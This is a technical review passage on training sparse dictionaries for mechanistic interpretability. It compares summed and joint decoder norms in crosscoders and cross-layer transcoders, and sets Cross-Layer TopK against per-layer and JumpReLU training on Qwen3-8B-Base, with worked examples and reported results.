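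None of these studies isolates the effect of the activation function. Dunefsky and colleagues used only ReLU, Paulo and colleagues only TopK, and Lieberum and colleagues only JumpReLU. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared two functions on the same layer and data in one codebase, but L0 and the number of live latents differed, and JumpReLU was trained with its own penalty and pre-activation loss. A clean test would match L0, initialization and the treatment of dead latents, and would include autoencoders to show whether JumpReLU helps them more than it helps transcoders. Until such a test is done, ease of training is a better basis for the choice than any measured advantage. TopK and BatchTopK are easier to train for a first transcoder because neither has a penalty to retune for the new target.

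## Weighting sparsity when a latent writes to several layers or models

A latent in a crosscoder or cross-layer transcoder has several decoder vectors, rather than the single one it would have in an autoencoder or per-layer transcoder, and its contribution to the output depends on all of them. Training these dictionaries therefore requires a way to combine the vectors' lengths into a single measure of the latent's size. The usual options are to add the lengths, or to concatenate the vectors and take the length of the result. With an L1 penalty, this choice largely determines whether latents appear to belong to only one layer or model.

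### With one decoder vector

If the penalty applies only to activations, training can reduce it without making them sparser, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors. An activation of 0.02 with a decoder vector of length 100 adds the same vector to the output as an activation of 2 with a decoder vector of length 1 in the same direction, but incurs a hundredth of the penalty.

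Instead of fixing the lengths, as in 2023, Anthropic let them vary from April 2024 and included them in the penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The product of activation and length is 2 in both of the cases above, so lengthening the decoder vector no longer lowers the penalty. Anthropic considered this the most important change to its training method since *Towards Monosemanticity*. With the full new method, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, even without resampling, but Anthropic had not tested each change separately.

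For a ReLU autoencoder, the lowest possible loss is the same whether the penalty is weighted by decoder vector length or the decoder vectors have a fixed length. This is because multiplying a latent's encoder vector and bias by a positive factor and dividing its decoder vector by the same factor changes neither the prediction nor the weighted penalty. Any advantage of the weighted penalty must therefore come from easier training.

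Anthropic also uses this rescaling after training to give every decoder vector a length of 1, so that a latent's activation equals the size of its contribution. A JumpReLU latent's threshold must be multiplied by the same factor as its encoder vector, because otherwise the rescaled dictionary would activate different latents. This step is missing from Anthropic's January 2025 description.

### Summed norm and joint norm

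Fixing lengths works poorly with several decoder vectors. If they all had length 1, every latent would contribute equally to every layer, and the crosscoder could not show where a feature is strong or absent. Lindsey and colleagues therefore weighted each activation by the sum of the latent's decoder lengths, its summed norm. The alternative is the joint norm, the length of all the decoder vectors joined into one:

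$$\text{summed norm} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert, \qquad \text{joint norm} = \sqrt{\sum_{\ell} \lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert^2}$$

| Latent's decoder vectors | Summed norm | Joint norm |
|---|---|---|
| Length 1 at one layer | 1 | 1 |
| Length 2 at one layer | 2 | 2 |
| Length 1 at each of 4 layers | 4 | 2 |
| Length 1 at each of 36 layers | 36 | 6 |

For *N* decoder vectors of equal length, the summed norm is proportional to *N* and the joint norm to √*N*. A latent that writes to four layers therefore gets the same penalty as four single-layer latents under the summed norm, but only the penalty of two under the joint norm.

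Lindsey and colleagues used the summed norm in all their experiments, for two reasons. It makes a crosscoder's loss comparable with the total loss of separate autoencoders, and it helps the crosscoder learn latents that are specific to one layer or model, whereas a crosscoder trained with the joint norm tends to learn only shared ones. They acknowledge that the joint norm might seem more natural. Minder and colleagues show why, since a crosscoder that uses it is an autoencoder trained on the concatenated activations of all the layers or models.

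To see the problem with comparing losses, suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 3 at each of four layers, and λ = 1. As in the earlier example of shrinkage, the best contribution in each of four separate autoencoders is 2.5, which gives a loss of 2.75 each, or 11 in total. A crosscoder can represent the feature with one latent, and with the summed norm its loss is also 11. With the joint norm, the four contributions act as one vector of length 6. The best length is then 5.5, and the loss is 0.25 + 5.5 = 5.75. This is about half the autoencoders' total, mainly because the joint norm penalizes a latent spread over several layers less than the summed norm does.

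Lindsey and colleagues concede that the joint norm achieves a better trade-off between reconstruction error and overall L0, and suggest that it may be preferable when neither of their two reasons applies. In the example, one latent is active under either norm, but the joint norm shrinks its contribution at each layer only from 3 to 2.75, while the summed norm shrinks it to 2.5, so the joint norm gives better reconstruction at the same L0. L0 counts a latent once regardless of how many layers it writes to, and the joint norm comes closer to doing the same. The summed norm instead measures how many latent-layer pairs are in use.

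### Why the summed norm makes latents exclusive

Take a crosscoder over two models, A and B, and a latent that always has the same activation when it fires. Its true contributions are 3 in model A and 0.4 in model B, and its decoder vectors already point in the right directions. If *u* and *v* are the sizes of the contributions it learns, its share of the loss with λ = 1 is

$$\text{summed norm:}\quad (3-u)^2 + (0.4-v)^2 + u + v$$

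$$\text{joint norm:}\quad (3-u)^2 + (0.4-v)^2 + \sqrt{u^2+v^2}$$

The summed version splits into a separate L1 problem for each model. Each contribution shrinks by λ/2 = 0.5, or to zero if it is smaller than 0.5, which gives *u* = 2.5 and *v* = 0.

The joint version treats the contributions as a single vector, (3, 0.4), with a length of 3.03. The penalty shortens this vector by 0.5 without changing its direction. This multiplies both contributions by 0.835, giving *u* = 2.50 and *v* = 0.33.

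The results differ because the two penalties rise at different rates when *v* is close to zero. Raising *v* slightly from zero lowers the error by 0.8 per unit. With the summed norm, the penalty rises by 1 per unit whatever the value of *u*, so *v* stays at zero. With the joint norm, the penalty hardly rises at first, just as the hypotenuse of a right triangle hardly lengthens when one side is long and the other starts to grow from zero. So *v* grows to 0.33, where the two rates match.

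With the summed norm, the latent therefore looks exclusive to model A, although model B has the same feature in a weaker form. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage and found that it occurs in L1 crosscoders. The cutoff also depends on λ. With λ = 0.6 instead of 1, *v* would be 0.1, and the latent would no longer look exclusive. The number of latents that look exclusive therefore depends on λ as well as on differences between the models.

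The scale of the activations matters for the same reason. If model B's activations were all twice as long, the contribution of 0.4 would become 0.8, and the summed-norm penalty would reduce it to 0.3 instead of zero. Lindsey and colleagues normalized each layer's activations separately before training. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), which trains one dictionary on four models at once, adds up each model's FVU instead of its squared error. It uses BatchTopK, partly because this keeps the number of active latents more stable when activation scales differ, and describes an L1 penalty with the summed norm as an alternative.

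The joint norm has the opposite weakness. In 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, reported that taking the norm over both models together does not produce exclusive latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with ReLU crosscoders on four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B:

- two identical copies of layer 12
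- the same copies, with the activations' main direction of variation doubled in one of them
- layers 12 and 16
- layer 12 partway through training and at the end

It counted a latent as exclusive if a measure of its relative decoder lengths was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Neither the joint-norm crosscoders nor the TopK crosscoders had any exclusive latents for any pair. This result is correct for two identical copies but less convincing for layers 12 and 16, since the layers between them could well compute something new.

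In theory, a joint-norm latent can be exclusive to one model if its contribution to the other is exactly zero. But Minder and colleagues point out that superposition can make even an exclusive latent correlate with other features in the second model. The second decoder vector can then help reconstruct those features, and the joint norm does little to stop it from growing.

### Competition between shared and exclusive latents

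The norm also affects whether a crosscoder represents a shared feature with one latent or two. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 and a decoder vector of length 2 in each model. With the summed norm, its penalty is 2 + 2 = 4. Two latents with the same activation, each writing to only one of the models, would give the same reconstruction and the same total penalty. Minder and colleagues use an equivalent argument to show that the L1 crosscoder loss does not favor the single shared latent. With the joint norm, the shared latent's penalty is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83 and the pair's is still 4, so the loss favors keeping the feature in one latent.

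When there are more features than latents, training favors shared features with either norm. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that with the summed norm, a shared latent has twice the penalty of an exclusive one but also reduces error in both models, so its net benefit is twice as large. Using the setup of the earlier examples, with λ = 1, a latent for a feature that contributes 3 to one model lowers the loss by 6.25. If the feature contributes 3 to both models, the latent lowers the loss by 12.5 with the summed norm and by 14.0 with the joint norm. An exclusive latent therefore has to reduce the error in some other way to stay in the dictionary. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is why exclusive latents tend to fire more often and respond to unrelated things.

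The joint norm increases the advantage of shared latents, so it is a poor choice for an L1 crosscoder meant to find differences between models. The summed norm finds candidate differences, but a latent's zero-length decoder vector for one model does not by itself show that the model lacks the feature.

### The joint norm inside a tanh penalty

Ameisen and colleagues chose the joint norm for their cross-layer transcoders, but put it inside a tanh penalty:

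$$\lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\big(c\, f_i^{\ell}\, \lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert_{\text{joint}}\big)$$

Here the sums cover every latent *i* at every layer ℓ. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes similar weighting for MOLT, a design that replaces each latent's decoder vector with a matrix. MOLT weights the penalty by the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which is the joint norm of its columns.

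The choice of norm matters much less for strongly active latents when the norm is inside a tanh, because the penalty levels off. In the two-model example, a tanh penalty with *c* = 4 leaves the contributions at almost exactly 3 and 0.4 with either norm. The table gives the penalty for a latent that writes to one layer and for one that writes to 36, with λ = 1, *c* = 4 and all decoder vectors of length 1.

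| Activation | One layer, either norm | 36 layers, joint norm | 36 layers, summed norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At an activation of 1, writing to another 35 layers adds almost nothing to the penalty.

Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, argue that extra decoder vectors add very little to the CLT sparsity penalty. This encourages latents in early layers to predict later outputs directly and bypass the model's intermediate steps. Their most promising remedy, which they had not tried, was to replace the joint norm with the summed norm, so that the penalty for *N* decoder vectors would grow roughly in proportion to *N* instead of √*N*.

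In a comment on their post, Jakob Hansen described experimenting "a little" with the summed norm while training CLTs for Qwen 3. Hansen reported that it made little difference to how L0 was spread across layers. It also widened the range of decoder norms, and therefore of activations multiplied by those norms, which made *c* harder to set. Hansen suggested that a separate penalty on decoder norms might help. Hansen gave no measurements, so this is one practitioner's observation rather than a controlled comparison. The transcoders from this work were released in BluelightAI's *Cross Layer Transcoders for the Qwen3 LLM Family*, which covers the two base models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

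Both of Hansen's observations are to be expected from the shape of the tanh. The penalty on *N* decoder vectors rises to *N* only if it is proportional to the norm. A tanh caps each latent's penalty at λ, so switching norms barely changes the penalty on latents that are already strongly active. To penalize each additional layer, one would have to apply the tanh to each decoder vector separately and sum the results.

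*c* is hard to set partly because the decoder norm grows with the number of layers a latent writes to. If each decoder vector has length 1, a latent that writes to one layer has a joint norm and a summed norm of 1, while a latent that writes to 36 layers has a joint norm of 6 and a summed norm of 36. A value of *c* that suits latents writing to one layer puts those writing to many layers on the flat part of the tanh, where the penalty has almost no gradient. A value low enough for latents writing to many layers makes the penalty nearly proportional to activation for those writing to one, which brings back shrinkage.

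### Ranking latents for TopK and BatchTopK

TopK and BatchTopK have no sparsity penalty that training could lower by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors, but ranking latents by activation alone is fair only if their decoder vectors have equal length. If the lengths can vary, the ranking must use each activation multiplied by a decoder norm.

The summed norm has the opposite effect in a ranking, where a larger norm helps a latent instead of penalizing it. Suppose two latents each have an activation of 1. One has decoder vectors of length 3 and 0 in two models, and the other has decoder vectors of length 2 in both. The summed norm ranks the shared latent higher, at 4 against 3. The joint norm ranks the exclusive latent higher, at 3 against 2.83. If the two latents' contributions are accurate and do not overlap with any others, removing the exclusive latent adds 9 to the squared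 error and removing the shared one adds 8. The joint norm therefore gives the ranking that minimizes the error, while the summed norm favors latents that write to several models.

Minder and colleagues nevertheless used the summed norm in their BatchTopK crosscoders, both to rank latents in training and to apply the fixed threshold afterward. They also tried the joint norm, but it did not find more latents that were truly specific to the chat model. In another variant, they ranked latents separately for each model, using only that model's decoder norm. This produced more latents that looked exclusive to the chat model, but more of them represented features that other latents already captured in the base model. They concluded that the bias toward shared latents probably helps prevent latents from falsely appearing exclusive to one model.

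Once BatchTopK has selected a latent, the loss does not penalize its decoder lengths. In the two-model example, the weaker contribution would stay at 0.4. The summed norm therefore does not cause complete shrinkage in a BatchTopK crosscoder, although it does in an L1 crosscoder.

For Cross-Layer TopK, Zhuo and colleagues rank all of a token's latents by activation times the joint norm. They describe this as common practice and cite Ameisen and colleagues, who used the joint norm in a penalty. In a CLT, the choice of norm also affects which layers' latents are active, because latents in early layers have more decoder vectors. In a 36-layer model, a first-layer latent with 36 decoder vectors of length 0.5 and a last-layer latent with one decoder vector of length 3 both have a joint norm of 3, but their summed norms are 18 and 3. Switching a TopK CLT to the summed norm would therefore favor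 early layers even more, which is the opposite of what Lange and colleagues wanted the summed norm to do in a penalty.

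## Sharing sparsity across layers in a cross-layer transcoder

An autoencoder or per-layer transcoder covers one layer and has one L0. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) covers all of a model's layers, so its active latents have to be divided among them. Training determines this division with JumpReLU, but with TopK the researcher has to fix either the number for each layer or only the total.

### The original objective and its tuning

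Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on a small 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used JumpReLU, and their loss is the sum of the squared errors across all layers plus the tanh penalty applied to the joint norm. They report that this combination gave a modestly better balance between error and L0 than the alternatives they tried, but they suspect that other activation functions and penalties could do about as well.

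They used the same λ for every dictionary size on the 18-layer model, from 300,000 to 10 million total latents. On Haiku, where the largest dictionary had 30 million, L0 rose with dictionary size unless they raised λ too. This is probably because λ sets how much an active latent must reduce the error to outweigh its penalty, and a larger dictionary contains more latents that reduce it by enough. They don't explain why the 18-layer model did not need the same adjustment. For both models they aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds, because early experiments at that level had produced graphs they could interpret.

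Finding the right λ takes a lot of compute at this scale. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one CLT for Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million latents and 3 billion tokens, would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-center GPU. Trying five values of λ would take about 19,000 hours.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later compared activation functions for CLTs in *The Circuits Research Landscape*. On GPT-2 small, JumpReLU with a tanh penalty did best, while ReLU with the same penalty and TopK were both reasonable choices. On Llama 3.2 1B, the three performed similarly. JumpReLU needed the most tuning, because L0 depends on λ, the coefficient *c* inside the tanh and the learning rate, and these settings interact. Poor combinations left many latents dead. The pre-activation loss kept more latents alive, but some of them contributed little to the computation, so a low count of dead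 latents can make a badly tuned CLT look better than it is.

### Why a fixed number per layer wastes latents

Keeping the *k* largest latents at each layer avoids tuning λ, but it wastes latents on tokens that need fewer than *k*. A CLT shares this problem with single-layer dictionaries, and it also wastes latents on layers that need fewer than *k*.

Zhuo and colleagues measured how reconstruction error varies across the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model. They trained a CLT with exactly 10 active latents per layer, a method they call Per-Layer TopK. Its FVU was 5% to 12% in the first few layers, above 40% in layers 15 to 19 and below 4% in the last layer. An eleventh latent at layer 17 may remove much more error than the tenth latent at a layer where FVU is already low.

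The total error is lowest when moving an active latent from any layer to any other would no longer reduce it. A JumpReLU penalty pushes training toward this point because it adds the same penalty for an active latent at every layer. Per-layer TopK can reach it only if the researcher knows the right *k* for each layer in advance. Someone training separate per-layer transcoders could measure the error of each one and adjust its *k*. In a CLT, changing *k* at one layer also changes the error at all later layers, because that layer's latents write to them.

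### The selection rule of Cross-Layer TopK

Zhuo and colleagues fix only the total number of active latents across layers. For each token, Cross-Layer TopK pools the latents of all *L* layers, ranks them by activation times joint norm, and selects the top *K* = *L* × *k*. The selected latents keep their activations, and the others become zero.

The example below has three layers with four latents each, and *k* = 2, so *K* = 6.

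| Layer | Scores | Per-Layer TopK keeps | Cross-Layer TopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.5, 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.4, 1.7, 1.2, 0.9 | 2.4, 1.7 | 2.4, 1.7, 1.2, 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.1, 0.4 | 1.1 |

Cross-Layer TopK drops the latents that score 0.3 and 0.4 and keeps those that score 1.2 and 0.9. A latent's score is the length of its output across all layers, taken as one vector. If the latents' contributions are accurate and do not overlap, this exchange adds 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 to the squared error and removes 1.44 + 0.81 = 2.25, for a net reduction of 2.

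The ranking is only meaningful if the targets at different layers have the same scale. Zhuo and colleagues scaled each layer's MLP outputs to an average length of √*n*, where *n* is the width of the residual stream. Without this scaling, layers with large outputs would have higher scores and get most of the latents, however easy those outputs were to predict.

Lindsey and colleagues had already tried selecting features across all layers, and across all layers and tokens in a batch. They described early results as competitive with ordinary TopK but published no detailed comparison.

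### Results on Qwen3-8B-Base

Zhuo and colleagues trained four kinds of CLT with 32,768 latents per layer, or about 1.2 million in total, on 3.2 billion tokens each. The three TopK methods lowered the limit on active latents per token from 3,600 to 360 over the first quarter of training, then kept it at 360. All three used the auxiliary loss for dead latents and pooled the selection in that loss across layers too.

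Cross-Layer BatchTopK pools latents across all layers and all tokens in a batch. It therefore has two rows in the table, one for batch selection during training and one for the fixed thresholds that replace it afterward.

| Method | L0 | FVU | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, in training | 360 | 26.98% | 3.0% |
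| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, at inference | 289 | 29.04% | – |

Pooling across layers lowered FVU by 0.57 percentage points. Zhuo and colleagues' scaling experiments help to put this in proportion. They trained further CLTs with different dictionary sizes and limits, and found that

$$\text{FVU} \propto m^{-0.16} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{FVU} \propto k^{-0.13}$$

where *m* is the number of latents per layer. Doubling the dictionary lowers FVU by about 11%, and doubling the limit lowers it by about 9%. By the second formula, the improvement from pooling is worth about as much as 17% more active latents, which is useful for a change that adds almost no cost.

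The improvement was uneven. FVU fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points in layers 15 to 19, the hardest to reconstruct, and by 2.0 points in layer 1. It rose in each of the last nine layers, by up to 2.2 points in layer 35.

These changes only partly follow how the latents are divided among layers. Most of layers 10 to 22 had 12 to 14 active latents, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16, while the last layer had 0.9. Between layers 5 and 27, the number of active latents in a layer had a correlation of 0.85 with the layer's FVU under Per-Layer TopK. But layer 3 had 13.8 active latents even though it is easy to predict. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to the ability of latents in early layers to write to every later layer with little overhead. Late layers need fewer latents of their own because earlier latents already predict part of their output.

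Decoder initialization may add to this pattern. Zhuo and colleagues drew every decoder weight from the same range, so a latent in the first layer, with 36 decoder vectors, starts with a joint norm six times that of a latent in the last layer, with one. Early latents therefore have a large advantage in the ranking when training begins. Initialization is probably not the main cause, because JumpReLU does not rank latents and still produced a similar division, with 1.4 to 28.5 active latents per layer and a peak also in layer 16.

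The best division also seems to depend on the model or the training setup. A Google DeepMind note in *The Circuits Research Landscape* describes CLTs in which the number of active latents generally rose with depth and then dropped sharply in the last few layers. Reusing the numbers from Qwen3-8B-Base in a Per-Layer TopK CLT for another model would therefore be risky.

Cross-Layer TopK can change the average number of active latents at each layer and can also divide the total differently for each token. Zhuo and colleagues did not test a CLT with fixed but unequal limits, such as 14 latents at layer 16 and one at layer 36 on every token. Such a test would show whether varying the division by token matters. If it does not, a short run with Cross-Layer TopK could supply the limits for a simpler model.

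### Replacement and completeness scores

Researchers mostly train CLTs to trace circuits, so FVU is only a proxy for what they want. Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores that measure how much of a computation a CLT's latents account for. Both are computed from an attribution graph, which describes how a model arrived at one prediction on one prompt.

The graph's nodes are the tokens' embeddings, the active latents and the predicted token's logit (the number from which the model computes that token's probability). An error node for each layer and token supplies the part of the MLP output that the CLT failed to predict. Each edge measures the direct linear effect of one node on another. Error nodes have no inputs, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one.

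To compute the scores, researchers take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the sum for all the edges into the same node, so that every node's inputs add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$. The matrix

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

then gives the total influence of each node on every other, over paths of any length. For the logit *t*, the scores are

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{\text{embeddings } e} B_{t,e}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, s_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

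where $s_v$ is the share of node *v*'s input that does not come from error nodes. The completeness sums cover the latents and the logit itself, which has a weight of 1.

Suppose the logit gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error node, and the latent gets half of its input from an embedding and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, since only this share of the influence can be traced back to the prompt. The completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.67. It is higher because it counts all of the logit's input from the latent, even though half of the latent's input is unexplained.

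Ameisen and colleagues found that moving from per-layer transcoders to CLTs improved these scores more than anything else they changed. On one example prompt, with 10 million latents in each case, the replacement score was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the per-layer transcoders. The completeness scores were closer, at 0.80 and 0.78.

Zhuo and colleagues averaged both scores over 100 prompts. They chose prompts on which the model predicted the next token correctly but not trivially.

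| Method | Replacement score | Completeness score | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 0.617 | 0.902 | 360 |
| JumpReLU | 0.589 | 0.897 | 452 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 0.578 | 0.889 | 289 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 0.577 | 0.894 | 360 |

Cross-Layer TopK scores best, but the differences in completeness are tiny. Its 0.04 gain in replacement score over Per-Layer TopK is more convincing, although Zhuo and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between prompts or training runs.

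JumpReLU comes second on both scores despite having by far the highest FVU. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its higher L0, which gives influence more paths through latents. FVU and the replacement score can also diverge for other reasons. Lindsey and colleagues found that the two metrics track each other closely within one architecture but not between architectures. When they fine-tuned per-layer skip transcoders for GPT-2 to match the original model's predictions, the divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but FVU hardly changed and the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

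A high replacement score does not show that the model itself computes its answer along the same paths, and Lange and colleagues argue that CLTs often skip steps.

### How strong was the JumpReLU baseline?

Zhuo and colleagues present their JumpReLU result as a comparison with existing CLT practice, but they replaced Ameisen and colleagues' tanh penalty with the quadratic L0 penalty from Gemma Scope 2, which they combined with Anthropic's pre-activation loss. They started thresholds at 0.03 and used a bandwidth of 1.0, half the value in Anthropic's January 2025 recipe.

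This matters most for Zhuo and colleagues' finding that JumpReLU cannot reach a target L0. The run had a target of 360 and stalled at 452. As with autoencoders, the quadratic penalty leaves L0 above its target, at the point where the penalty's slope equals the reduction in error from one more latent. With λ = 5, the slope at an L0 of 452 is 4 × 5 × (452 − 360)/360 ≈ 5.1, so one more latent was still reducing the error by about 5.1. A larger λ or a lower target would have brought L0 closer to 360. Each latent reduces the error somewhat more at a lower L0, perhaps by 6.6 at 360 if the scaling law for *k* also holds here. In that case, a target of about 270 would have ended near 360. Finding that target would take at least one extra run, which supports their complaint about the tuning required, but it does not mean that JumpReLU cannot reach a desired L0.

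The dead latents are a more serious problem. They made up 41.2% of the JumpReLU dictionary, so it was effectively much smaller than the others. The scaling laws allow a rough estimate of the effect. They predict an FVU of about 26.3% for a Cross-Layer TopK model with an L0 of 452 and no dead latents, and about 28.6% for one with a dictionary 41.2% smaller. JumpReLU's actual FVU was 32.17%, so the dead latents explain about two fifths of the gap between it and the full-size TopK model.

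That could be a weakness of JumpReLU, or the run may have needed different settings. Since many latents die if L0 falls too quickly, a slower increase in λ might have helped. The pre-activation loss might also have been too weak. Zhuo and colleagues used Anthropic's coefficient of 0.000003, while Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, used a coefficient ten times as large in JumpReLU CLTs for image models. In autoencoders, the post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* found Anthropic's complete recipe easier to train than DeepMind's earlier one, but there is no similar evidence for Zhuo and colleagues' hybrid of the two.

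By contrast, *The Circuits Research Landscape* reports that JumpReLU with a tanh penalty did better on GPT-2 than TopK applied to each layer. However, those CLTs were trained on only 100 million tokens and compared by replacement score instead of FVU. A direct test would be to train a JumpReLU CLT with the tanh penalty on Qwen3-8B-Base, adjust λ to reach an L0 of 360, and compare the result with Cross-Layer TopK. Until someone runs that test, the Cross-Layer TopK study is good evidence for pooling latents across layers in TopK, but weak evidence against JumpReLU with the tanh penalty, which Ameisen and colleagues used.

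### The thresholds in Cross-Layer BatchTopK

Cross-Layer BatchTopK had the lowest FVU in training, at 26.98%, and lost its advantage only when thresholds replaced batch selection at inference. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that this change makes it a poor choice, but it probably lost its advantage because of how they set the thresholds.

They write that they followed the original procedure, but they gave each latent its own threshold. To set it, they averaged the latent's smallest surviving activation from each training batch in which it was active. Bussmann and colleagues instead averaged each batch's smallest surviving activation across all latents, which gives one threshold for the whole dictionary.

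The difference is large for rare latents. Suppose the cutoff in every batch is 1.0. A common latent is active thousands of times per batch, so its smallest surviving activation, and therefore its threshold, is always close to 1.0. A rare latent is active once in each of three batches, at 1.2, 1.8 and 3.0. Each of these is the latent's smallest surviving activation in that batch, so its threshold is their average, 2.0. At inference, this threshold removes the activations of 1.2 and 1.8, which training would have kept. A single threshold of 1.0 keeps all three.

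Zhuo and colleagues recognize this bias and explain that L0 fell from 360 to 289 because their thresholds are too high, especially for rare latents. But they treat the bias as a fault of BatchTopK, when the single threshold would largely avoid it. In a CLT, that threshold has to apply to the selection score (activation times joint norm) instead of the activation alone. Each of their batches has 8,192 tokens and keeps about 2.9 million activations, so the cutoff should hardly vary between batches, and its average should give an L0 close to 360 on similar text.

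The lower L0 explains only part of the rise in FVU. By the scaling law, a CLT trained with 289 active latents should have an FVU of about 27.8%, but the CLT with thresholds had 29.04%. Losing mainly rare latents evidently raised FVU more than a lower limit would have.

In autoencoders, replacing the batch selection with a single threshold does not seem to hurt. *BatchTopK*, the July 2024 post that introduced the method, reports that the replacement slightly improved results. This has not been tested in CLTs. Even if it holds there, the advantage of Cross-Layer BatchTopK over Cross-Layer TopK is only 0.09 points of FVU, and one of the two figures comes from training while the other comes from a validation set. Cross-Layer TopK needs no threshold, because its selection depends only on the token.

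### Why a fixed count makes training faster

Almost all the arithmetic in training a CLT is in the decoder. Each latent in a 36-layer model has 18.5 decoder vectors on average but only one encoder vector. Only the active latents contribute to a prediction, so a program that reads just their decoder vectors could skip nearly all of the decoder arithmetic.

JumpReLU makes this difficult because its straight-through estimator also uses latents just below their thresholds. For each one, the estimator requires the dot product of its decoder vectors with the remaining error at every layer the latent writes to. With Zhuo and colleagues' settings, the window around a new threshold extends from −0.47 to 0.53, so at the start of training it includes inactive latents that make up roughly a third of the dictionary. The pre-activation loss also adds gradients for inactive latents, but these require only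 the lengths of the decoder vectors.

Ameisen and colleagues thought that these gradients might not matter much, or that they could switch to another activation function, but they had not tested either idea. With TopK, the latents outside the top *K* get no gradient from the reconstruction error, so the program can ignore their decoder vectors in both the forward and backward passes. The auxiliary loss gives gradients to dead latents, but it selects at most *K* of them per token.

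A fixed count also helps when many GPUs share the work. Usually, each GPU holds some of the latents, with their encoder and decoder vectors, and computes its part of the prediction for every layer. The GPUs must then add up these parts, which for Qwen3-8B-Base are 36 vectors of 4,096 numbers, or about 147,000 numbers per token.

Zhuo and colleagues instead divided the decoder by output dimension, following a design described by Lindsey and colleagues. It works in four steps:

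1. Each GPU computes the scores of its own latents and proposes its *K* best for each token.
2. The GPUs compare the proposed scores to find the *K*-th highest overall.
3. Every GPU receives the activations and positions of the latents that reach this cutoff.
4. Each GPU predicts its own share of the output dimensions and computes the error there.

The GPUs exchange 360 latents per token instead of full predictions. Because this number never changes, the memory and communication requirements are known in advance. With JumpReLU, the number varies between tokens and during training, while BatchTopK fixes only the total for the batch.

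On 128 GPUs, the new arrangement reduced the time per training step from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds, a 2.9-fold speedup. Most of the reduction came from dividing the decoder differently, which on its own brought the time down to 0.552 seconds, even with a program that still multiplied by all the zeros. Zhuo and colleagues' formulas imply that the full method does about 56 times less arithmetic, so other work, such as reading memory, must take up most of the remaining time.

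The speedup is for one way of running a Cross-Layer TopK model over another, not for Cross-Layer TopK over JumpReLU. Per-Layer TopK could use the same method because it also fixes the number of active latents. JumpReLU can also use sparse computation. *CLT-Forge* monitors L0 during training and switches to a sparse decoder once L0 is low enough. The break-even point is about 100 active latents for a dictionary 32 times as wide as the residual stream, and lower for narrower dictionaries. On Llama 3.2 1B, L0 fell below 100 about a third of the way through training. A sparse decoder that reads only active latents drops the straight-through gradients of inactive latents, unless the program computes them separately.

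### What the libraries and recent projects use

The two main open libraries for training CLTs make different choices. *CLT-Forge* supports TopK, but its published CLTs use JumpReLU with the tanh penalty, the joint norm and a loss on inactive latents. Its best settings used a λ of 2 for GPT-2 and 12 for Llama 3.2 1B, so one model's λ is a poor guide to another's. The L0 values were 10.0 and 22.5, probably averaged per layer, which would make the totals about 120 and 360. The CLTs explained about 75% of the variance in both models. In the GPT-2 run, the explained variance peaked early and then fell as λ rose, while the number of dead latents grew. Seeing both together may mean that λ is rising too fast or too far.

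The other library is *Cross-Layer Coding* (Tigges, 2025), distributed as decode-clt. Its documentation recommends training with BatchTopK and a limit of about 200, then converting the result to JumpReLU, but the training script uses JumpReLU by default.

The conversion first sets a threshold for each latent based on the smallest values that survived selection, so these initial thresholds have the same bias as Zhuo and colleagues' thresholds. To calibrate them, the script measures each layer's L0 under the original BatchTopK selection and searches for a factor to multiply all of that layer's thresholds by so that they give the same L0. Tigges calls this step crucial and reports that the calibrated CLT often performs better than it did at the end of training.

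Calibration would have prevented the fall from 360 to 289, but it cannot remove the bias against rare latents. In the earlier example, the common latent had a threshold of 1.0 and the rare one 2.0. Multiplying both by 0.8 lowers them to 0.8 and 1.6. The common latent now keeps weak activations that training would have removed, while an activation of 1.2 on the rare latent is still cut. Starting from a single threshold on the score and then calibrating each layer might work better, but nobody has published a comparison.

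Outside these libraries, JumpReLU with the tanh penalty remains common. Chen and colleagues used it to train CLTs on vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens. They kept *c* = 4 from Anthropic's recipe but tried five values of λ and four dictionary sizes. Raising L0 or enlarging the dictionary explained more variance but made individual latents less specific. After testing on one model, they chose an L0 of 35 and 6,144 latents, then used the same settings for three others.

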